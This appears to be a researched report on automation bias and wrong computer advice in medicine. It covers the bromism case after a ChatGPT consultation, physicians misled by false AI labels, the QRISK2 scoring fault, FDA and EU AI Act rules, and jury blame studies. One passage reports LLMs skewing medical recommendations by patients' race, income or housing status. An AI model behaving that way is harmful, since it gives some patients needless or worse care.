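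### Bromide in place of salt

Patients can act on flawed chatbot advice before anyone checks it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the widely reported case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide, which he bought online. Three months later he arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. He had bromism, a form of poisoning common in the early twentieth century, when people took bromide as a sedative.

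BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* points out that the doctors could not check what ChatGPT had told him. It may have made the dangerous mistake of recommending bromide as a food. Or it may have named bromide as a substitute for chloride in some other use, such as cleaning, and he may have misunderstood. Such a misunderstanding would resemble the failures in the Oxford trial, where the user and the LLM did not give each other the information they needed. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticizes newspaper headlines for making the case more sensational than the journal article did.

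This case shows that a patient can act on a chatbot's answer for months without a doctor or anyone else to catch a mistake. A pharmacist might have asked what the bromide was for. The man seems not to have suspected it. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* reports that when he reached the hospital, he claimed that his neighbour was poisoning him. A single case cannot show how often this happens, or whether the man would have followed the same suggestion from a person or a website.

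## One error repeated across many patients

The man who replaced his salt with bromide had three months in which his own symptoms might have made him doubt the substitution. A doctor who relies on a faulty program should be better able to discover the fault, because the doctor sees the results in many patients. If doctors learn from those results, they will correct their misplaced trust. Otherwise a mistake can continue for years, and a software mistake can affect thousands of clinics at once.

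### Sixty patients with misleading labels

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would learn from their own results that an AI had misclassified their patients. They recruited the physicians online and asked them to treat a fictitious disease with an experimental drug. Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly predicted how well each patient would respond, labelling 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

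The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

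| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the false label harmed simulated patients. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled "high sensitivity" would recover, but only 14 of the 30 labelled "low sensitivity". A physician who noticed this difference might take it as confirmation that the AI's label was right, when in fact fewer patients in the second group recovered because the physician had treated fewer of them.

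To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare the two groups using only the patients who received the drug. Those patients recovered equally often in both groups, but the average physician treated only about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With samples that small, equal recovery rates are compatible with a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points. The physicians' ratings differed by 18.5 points, so a physician with good reason to believe the label could reasonably have kept believing it. The first experiment is therefore weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it seems.

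The physicians' error is harder to excuse in the second experiment, because the average physician left about 25 patients untreated and could see that most of them recovered anyway. When 70% of patients recover without a drug, the drug cannot raise the recovery rate by more than 30 percentage points, yet the physicians rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for one group of patients and 47.2 for the other. The higher ratings in both experiments are close to 70, which suggests that many physicians reported how often treated patients recovered and ignored the untreated ones. That does not explain the lower ratings, however, because 70% of the treated "low sensitivity" patients also recovered.

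As in several earlier experiments, people's stated opinions of the computer did not predict how they responded to it. Physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of five on average. Those who rated it higher, or who had a more positive attitude towards AI in general, did not follow its labels significantly more closely.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and probably assumed somebody had already validated the AI. Most doctors also learn to follow protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, since the people who write them usually have more data than any one doctor. These reasons justify following the labels at first more than they justify the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 results. The ratings matter for rules such as the EU's AI Act, which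 rely on a human overseer to notice when a system is wrong.

### The same mistake without an AI

Like most of the studies described so far, these experiments had no human adviser for comparison. But an earlier study by the same researchers, *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025), suggests that the computer was not essential. Lay people (99 internet users in the first experiment and 170 psychology students in the second) did almost the same task, with 60 patients and the same recovery rates. The instructions said that the patients had been classified by their expected sensitivity to the drug, but did not attribute the classification to an AI.

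The lay people also rated the drug more effective for the patients labelled more sensitive, whether it worked or not. The failure to learn therefore does not depend on the AI label, and an official-looking category seems to be enough to cause it.

In the 2025 study, some participants read that money for the drug was tight and others that it was plentiful, although both groups could afford to treat everybody. When the drug worked, participants with a plentiful budget treated the two categories of patients about equally often, which gave them balanced evidence that the labels were wrong. They still rated the drug as significantly more effective for the supposedly sensitive patients. The label must have influenced their beliefs directly, as well as through their choice of whom to treat.

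The physicians in 2026 withheld the working drug from many more "low sensitivity" patients than the lay participants in 2025 did. The mention of AI may have made the physicians more deferential, or their medical training may have. The 2025 participants also saw a display of how much money remained and were told to heal as many patients as possible, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of the AI.

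Psychologists call the belief that a useless treatment works a causal illusion, and other research on it gives little reason to expect that more practice would help. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* found that the illusion persisted even after participants read the medical records of a long series of patients, with no AI involved. Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the problem either, since *Reducing the causal illusion* (2025) found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the illusion. Teaching people what to look for has worked better. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* describes short workshops in which adolescents and undergraduates learned to consider how often patients recover without a treatment. Afterwards they were less prone to the illusion, partly because they gave the treatment to fewer patients and so saw more of what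 happened without it.

### Seven years of wrong heart-risk scores

Doctors in a real clinic rarely get feedback as quickly or clearly as the physicians in this experiment, and an incident in the UK shows how long a fault can last without it. QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. General practitioners (GPs) use it to decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. The software company TPP built a QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, a patient record system that about 2,600 general practices used. In 2016 it emerged that this calculator had been giving some patients the wrong score.

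The formula itself was sound. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), the calculator lacked some diagnosis codes, and there were also mistakes in matching QRISK2's codes to SystmOne's. The calculator could therefore misread a patient's medical history. According to NHS England's letter to practices, reproduced in *In full* by the GP magazine Pulse, scores could be wrong when the calculator filled in its fields from the patient's record. Scores were unaffected if GPs cleared the fields and typed in the details themselves, or used the QRISK2 website.

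Some of the faults dated from 2009, so they lasted about seven years. Management in Practice reported that TPP identified the coding errors in April 2016 and that the MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, wrote to practices on 11 May. However, GP leaders told Pulse that pop-up messages had been warning of possible inaccuracies for some months before TPP disabled the calculator. MHRA (2016) announced on 9 June that the problem was fixed.

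NHS England told Pulse that as many as 260,000 patients might have received inaccurate scores, or up to 100 in an average practice. TPP put the number at 260,000 to 270,000. These figures seem to count the records that practices needed to review rather than the scores that were wrong. To find the patients most in need of review, TPP calculated new scores from current records and looked for people who had moved across a treatment threshold. Some had crossed it because they had grown older or started taking statins. The priority groups would also have missed any patients whose scores were wrong but had not crossed a threshold.

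### Why nobody noticed

Neither MHRA's statement nor NHS England's letter explains why GPs overlooked the fault for so long. One possible reason is that the average gap between the old and new scores was fairly small, so most wrong scores would have looked plausible. Another may be that to catch the fault, a doctor would have had to enter a patient's details by hand and compare the results, repeating the work the software was supposed to save.

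Patients' health could not have revealed the fault either. Suppose the calculator gave 100 patients a risk of 8% when their true risk was 12%. Over ten years, about 12 of them would have a heart attack or stroke instead of the expected eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A practice with 100 affected patients would have been even less likely to notice, because some of its scores were too high and others too low. The fault was also discovered before any patient's ten years had passed.

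Trust in computers may have played a part, but GPs also had official instructions to follow. "It's the tool we've been told to use," William Beeby, a GP representative, told Pulse. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to doctors in England, recommended using the score. If NICE had published a printed risk table with an error, GPs might have followed that for years too.

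### Was anyone harmed?

No official statement or press report shows that the fault injured a particular patient or gives a total for the harm. MHRA described the overall risk to the affected patients as low. TPP said that most of the errors were too small to have changed anyone's treatment, and that only a "handful" of patients had crossed a treatment threshold because of them and would need to see their GP again. TPP had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but NHS England also said in its letter that the average gap was small and that the main risk was to patients near a threshold.

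A low risk to each patient can still add up to considerable harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a handful means five patients in each practice, or 13,000 altogether, and that half of them missed out on statins they should have been offered. If statins would have prevented three heart attacks or strokes over ten years for every 100 patients who missed out, the fault would cause about 195. That is about one for every 13 practices in a decade, so no GP would see a pattern. The true figure could be far lower, particularly if practices found these patients soon after 2016.

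TPP sent practices lists of affected patients in May, but NHS England later found that about half of the practices had not opened theirs, according to Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores*. Even a prompt review could not always show whether the error had led to an unnecessary prescription. If a patient on statins now scored below 10%, the patient might never have needed the drug, or the drug might be working. NHS England advised GPs to explain this uncertainty and let the patient choose whether to continue.

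### The arithmetic of shared errors

The QRISK2 incident shows how computers could do more harm because their mistakes reach more people, even if nobody trusts them too much. But reaching more people does not by itself mean more mistakes per patient. If 260,000 patients receive advice that is wrong 5% of the time, the expected number who receive wrong advice is 13,000, whether they all use one program or see human advisers.

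The difference appears when a patient seeks a second opinion. Two doctors who each err on 5% of cases, and whose errors are unrelated, will both be wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If two clinics rely on the same software, which also errs on 5% of cases, and enter the same information, both will be wrong on 5%. The second opinion then gives the patient no protection, and the clinics' agreement may make the patient and the doctors more confident in the mistake.

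Most pairs of advisers fall between these extremes. If *e* is the error rate of each and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if the advisers always err together), then

share of cases where both are wrong = *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

The table applies this formula to an error rate of 5%. The last column shows how often the second adviser is also wrong when the first one is.

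| Correlation (*ρ*) | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Second also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 7.6% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.8% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 100% |

The third column matters because when one adviser is right and the other is wrong, their disagreement gives somebody a reason to look at the case again. Two copies of the same program always produce the same advice from the same information, so comparing them never provides that reason.

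The extra harm depends on how often patients get a second opinion. Suppose one patient in ten gets one, and every disagreement ends with the right answer. If the two clinics' errors were unrelated, 4.5% of all patients would end up with wrong advice, compared with 5% if both clinics used the same software. That is about a tenth more harm, even though both kinds of adviser are equally accurate and equally trusted. The difference would be much larger in breast screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram. Replacing both with copies of one program would raise the share of patients with wrong advice from 0.25% to 5%.

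Shared errors also tend to need review at the same time. A practice can deal with a few unrelated mistakes a month as part of its ordinary work. The QRISK2 fault left the average practice with up to 100 records to review at once, which may be one reason so many practices left their lists unopened.

### One correction for every copy

Software partly makes up for this because a single correction can repair every copy. Once TPP had the right codes, it could restore the calculator to all the SystmOne practices within days, faster than anyone could correct a misconception held by thousands of GPs. TPP could also search the records to list patients who might have had a wrong score. There would have been no such list if GPs had made the same number of wrong estimates using their own judgement.

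The value of a quick repair depends on how soon somebody finds the fault. If 2,600 doctors each had a misconception that affected 5% of their patients throughout a 30-year career, a program with the same error rate that went uncorrected for seven years would cause less than a quarter as many mistakes. But if doctors usually discovered their misconceptions within two years, the program would cause three and a half times as many. The QRISK2 fault took seven years to find and roughly six weeks to repair, so earlier detection would have prevented far more wrong scores than a faster repair. Repairing the calculator also did not undo the decisions that GPs had already based on it.

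### Mistakes that doctors share

Human errors are also correlated, because doctors study similar textbooks, follow the same guidelines and have similar blind spots. Radiologists, for instance, often miss disease in the same parts of a chest X-ray. Vinas and colleagues cite evidence that the first digit of a patient's age can influence treatment, so doctors may treat a 70-year-old differently from a 69-year-old. A second doctor with the same habit would be unlikely to catch the error.

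Guidelines can spread a mistake as widely as software does. In 2014, NICE lowered the ten-year risk above which it recommended statins from 20% to 10%. If the lower threshold is right, GPs who followed the earlier guidance did not offer a useful drug to patients whose risk was between 10% and 20%. That would have affected patients in every practice, including practices whose software worked correctly.

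Comparing 0.25% with 5% therefore exaggerates the difference between doctors and software. If the correlation between two doctors' errors is only 0.2, they will both be wrong on 1.2% of cases, nearly five times as many as if their errors were unrelated. Two copies of a program would still be wrong together about four times as often as those doctors. But a doctor and a program can protect patients from each other's mistakes only if the doctor judges the case independently, which a GP who reads the program's score first and then agrees with it has not done.

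### Answers that change with the wording

An LLM may not repeat an error as consistently as a risk calculator does, because it can give two users different answers about the same patient. In the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage led to opposite advice. This inconsistency is a fault, but it means a second consultation can sometimes expose a mistake. If the two answers differ, at least one is probably wrong, and the user has a reason to ask a doctor.

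How much protection this offers is unclear. *From Responses to Behaviour*, an article on testing clinical LLMs, notes that the research it discusses used identical prompts throughout and so could not show how often an LLM's advice changes when doctors phrase the same case differently. If an error comes from the model's training, rephrasing the question may not remove it. Clinics that use different LLMs may share fewer errors, although models trained on similar text could still have many in common.

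Some of the variation is also systematic. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* describes research in which LLMs changed their recommendations according to a patient's race, income, housing status or other social characteristics, even when the medical condition was the same. The LLMs more often referred some groups for urgent care or mental health assessments they did not need. A second doctor who describes such a patient in the same terms will probably get the same skewed advice, though leaving out the patient's housing status may improve it.

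## How regulators, courts and the public treat a wrong computer answer

A doctor can ask a colleague for an opinion without a regulator's permission, but a company may need approval to sell a program that gives the same opinion. One good reason for the difference is that a program can repeat a mistake in thousands of clinics, as the QRISK2 calculator did. Regulators in the United States and the European Union also cite a psychological reason, automation bias, in their rules.

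### The American exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most diagnostic software as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Finally, its developer must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation and not rely primarily on the software.

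These conditions do not classify software by how badly it misleads people. Programs that read X-rays, mammograms or ECGs count as devices because they analyse images or signals. But the FDA lists warnings about drug interactions and allergies among the exempt functions, provided the prescriber can review their basis, even though faulty alerts of a similar kind misled many of the students in Lyell's experiment. Software that gives recommendations to patients does not qualify for the exemption.

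To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output alert the doctor to missing or unexpected data. If a GP had seen which diagnoses the QRISK2 calculator counted, they might have noticed that one was missing.

However, the condition concerns whether a doctor can check the advice, and people often don't check even when they can. The students in Lyell's and Skitka's studies could all check the computer's advice for themselves, and many still followed its mistakes.

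### Single answers and urgent decisions

In the 2022 version of its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, FDA relied on the idea of automation bias to distinguish programs that support a doctor's judgement from those that replace it. It reasoned that people are more likely to accept a single answer than one item from a list, and that in an emergency they have too little time to consider other information. FDA therefore refused the exemption to software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, software for urgent decisions, and software that calculated a patient's risk of a disease.

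FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended diagnosis or treatment | Regulated | FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk scores | Regulated | FDA will not enforce device rules for some scores |
| Urgent decisions | Regulated | Still regulated |
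| Where automation bias appears | Mainly under the third condition, as a reason to distrust single answers and urgent advice | Under the fourth condition, as a reason to distrust urgent advice |

For example, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules on software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It will still regulate similar software that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours. The QRISK2 calculator estimated risk over ten years, so GPs had plenty of time to review its scores, but its faults still lasted seven years.

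Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision does not fundamentally deregulate this software, although it quotes the FDA commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The change to single recommendations is the most relevant to this report, because FDA has dropped its earlier argument that they make automation bias more likely. The ECG experiment by Novotny and colleagues gave that argument some support, though its lists of suggestions always included the correct one.

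FDA kept the argument about urgency, but the medical evidence for it is no stronger. In Rosbach's study, a countdown did not make pathologists reverse more of their correct answers. The rule on urgent decisions can still be justified more simply, because a doctor with no time to check advice cannot catch a mistake in it, whether the advice came from a program or a colleague.

FDA cites only a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings to support its account of automation bias. The law firm Cooley objects in a commentary, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), that the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones. The paper's age is a minor problem, because later medical experiments also show that wrong computer advice misleads doctors. Neither the paper nor these experiments provide much evidence on whether a colleague's wrong advice would mislead doctors less.

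### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*) requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which can include AI in medical devices. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much ("automation bias"). This last requirement applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as most diagnostic AI does.

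Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names and, to their knowledge, the first cognitive bias named in any EU law. They found little in the Act's legislative history to explain the choice. The European Parliament had warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgement, and cited experiments showing that AI could then take on more than the supporting role its designers intended. But people who trust a program more than themselves don't necessarily trust it more than a colleague. A junior doctor, for example, might reasonably trust both a good program and a senior colleague more than their own judgement.

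Awareness is also a weak remedy. Skitka's students were warned and the physicians in Pakistan were trained, but people in both groups still followed a computer's mistakes. In the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians kept believing a false classification even after they saw their patients' results.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act gives providers too much of the responsibility. Providers must make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias, while the organisations that use the system must assign competent people to oversee it. But working conditions can also cause automation bias, and a hospital largely controls those conditions. For instance, it can hide the AI's result until the doctor has read the image, as the Stockholm hospital did. The Act lets a provider identify such measures for the hospital to carry out, but the provider cannot supervise every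 reading room.

The awareness requirement may also be difficult to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is hard to prove in a particular case, partly because the correct decision is often unknown. Even when it is known, an investigator has to work out what the doctor would have decided without the program. A hospital that records doctors' answers before and after they see the program's advice would have that evidence, but many hospitals keep no such record.

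Article 14 has a stronger safeguard for AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Diagnoses have no similar requirement. Extending the rule to medicine would be expensive, and it would help less if both doctors saw the AI's answer first, because a wrong answer could mislead them both in the same way.

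None of these duties yet applies to AI in medical devices. The EU postponed them through an amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm CMS reports that high-risk duties will begin on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Standalone systems were originally due to comply by 2 August 2026. The law firm Freshfields explains that the technical standards companies need to demonstrate compliance were not going to be ready in time.

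### Do the rules need machines to be worse?

FDA and the EU both say that people rely on computers too much, but neither says that a computer's mistakes are harder to resist than a colleague's. The evidence partly supports them, because wrong computer advice does make people less accurate. But if their rules are based on the assumption that the same advice from a person would do less damage, that assumption has little support. Gaube and colleagues found no clear difference between advice labelled as coming from a computer and advice labelled as coming from a person, and the Stockholm panel rejected the AI's false alarms more often than a radiologist's.

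Rules on medical software can be sensible even if doctors would accept a colleague's mistakes as readily as a computer's, because a safeguard is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. The law also controls colleagues' advice, though mostly by regulating the people who give it. A consultant needs years of training and a licence, can lose that licence, and can answer questions about an opinion. Software can't qualify as a doctor, so a regulator has to examine how it was tested and what information it gives users.

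To decide how accurate a program must be, a regulator needs to know whether doctors catch its mistakes as often as they catch a human's. Suppose a radiologist makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases and colleagues catch half of them, leaving 25. If doctors also catch half of the program's mistakes, it can make 50 without doing more harm than the radiologist. If they catch only a quarter, it can make no more than about 33. Experiments that test only a computer's advice cannot show which limit is right, because they don't measure how many of the radiologist's mistakes doctors would catch.

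Focusing narrowly on automation bias may also lead people to overlook useful protections against bad human advice. AHRQ lists other risks when doctors review AI output, including confirmation bias and functional fixedness, which is difficulty thinking beyond the most obvious solution. A colleague's suggestion could cause either one. Making a diagnosis before hearing anyone else's might therefore protect a doctor from a confident consultant's mistakes as well as a program's.

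### Blame for the hospital

People also assign blame differently after errors in human and automated advice, which affects how hospitals and doctors use that advice. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of this difference. In the first, participants judged a hospital after an injury attributed to an AI, a doctor or both. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, where Kim works, people held the hospital more responsible and were more inclined to take legal action if AI was involved than if only a doctor was.

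The second study varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. In one arrangement, the AI did the main task with limited supervision. In another, it produced an answer for the doctor to review. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's input. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less in the third arrangement and said they were less likely to complain.

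Kim suggests that people react badly because they doubt that an AI can understand their particular case. They may also feel that the hospital has handed its duties to a machine, which would explain why the doctor's involvement made such a difference. However, participants were judging events described to them, and far fewer people may sue than say they would.

If the pattern holds in practice, hospitals have a stronger incentive to prevent a program's mistakes than a doctor's, which could make the program's mistakes rarer. It also gives them a reason to have doctors assess patients independently, as Xu and colleagues recommend. But a hospital could avoid some complaints, without preventing any injuries, by describing its doctors as closely involved even if they approve nearly everything the AI suggests.

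Distrust of AI can also cause errors. Cambridge Judge Business School describes another 2026 experiment, by Kim, Reis and others, in which people reported symptoms less well when they believed they were communicating with an AI rather than a doctor. The differences were moderate, but a chatbot is more likely to give bad advice when it receives a worse description. Distrust may therefore add to the gap the Oxford trial found between an LLM's accuracy on written cases and its accuracy with real users.

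### Blame for the radiologist

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked American adults to act as jurors and judge the doctor, rather than the hospital as in the Cambridge studies. One group of 652 people read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed, and another group of 682 read about a radiologist who had missed a cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI that had examined the same scan.

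| What the AI did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Also missed it, and only 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| Found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists fared worst when they had missed something that the AI found. The share of participants who sided with the patient was higher than in the version without AI, by 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. Telling participants that half of the AI's alarms were false removed this increase in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case, it reduced the increase by only about 6 points, which could be due to chance.

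When the AI had also missed the problem, participants were not clearly more lenient than when there was no AI. The differences were 2 and 6 points, which could easily arise by chance with about 130 people in each group. But participants who also learned that the AI's all-clears were nearly always right were much more lenient about the missed brain bleed. A wrong answer from a program with a good record may therefore give a doctor some protection in court.

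Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other, so these percentages do not predict verdicts. But the percentages still give doctors a reason to worry about disagreeing with an AI.

### How fear of liability can produce deference

When an AI flags a scan that a radiologist thinks is normal, ordering another test is the legally safer choice, even if the radiologist has no confidence in the AI. If the patient turns out to be healthy, they have lost some time and perhaps been worried, but they are unlikely to sue. If the radiologist sends the patient home and the patient has cancer, the AI's warning may become evidence in court.

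A simple calculation shows how this could change a decision. Suppose the radiologist considers only the legal risk, and without AI would order another test for anyone with more than a 2% chance of cancer. If the AI's warning raises the chance of losing a lawsuit over a missed cancer from 65.2% to 78.7%, the same legal risk now arises at a lower chance of cancer:

2% × 65.2 / 78.7 ≈ 1.7%

The radiologist would send home a patient with a 1.8% chance of cancer if there were no AI, but would order a test if the AI had flagged the scan. This happens even if the warning doesn't change the radiologist's estimate of that chance. The warning might also make the patient more likely to sue, which would further lower the threshold for ordering a test.

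This pressure mainly encourages doctors to accept false alarms, because ignoring an alarm carries the greater legal risk. It gives them less reason to accept an all-clear they doubt, since ordering an extra test remains legally safe. But if a reliable program's all-clear protects them in court, they may have less reason to look for what it missed. Fear of liability could then contribute to both commission and omission errors.

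Legal risk evidently does not always determine whether radiologists act on an AI's warning. The Stockholm panel dismissed 95% of the warnings that came from the AI alone, though Swedish radiologists may worry less about lawsuits than American ones do.

Hospital records would not show whether doctors deferred to a program because they trusted it or because they feared a lawsuit. Experiments with invented patients would mostly miss the effect of that fear, because nobody can sue the participants. The two causes also need different remedies. Reminding doctors about automation bias would not help those who already doubt the program but expect a jury to side with it. Telling jurors how often the program raises false alarms might help, as it did in the brain-bleed case.

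Bernstein and colleagues did not test how jurors would respond if a second radiologist, rather than an AI, had spotted the problem. Jurors might judge a doctor just as harshly for ignoring a colleague's warning. But a program can save its result for every scan, while a colleague may give an opinion in conversation and leave no record. Disagreeing with the program may therefore leave evidence for a patient's lawyer more often than disagreeing with a colleague does.
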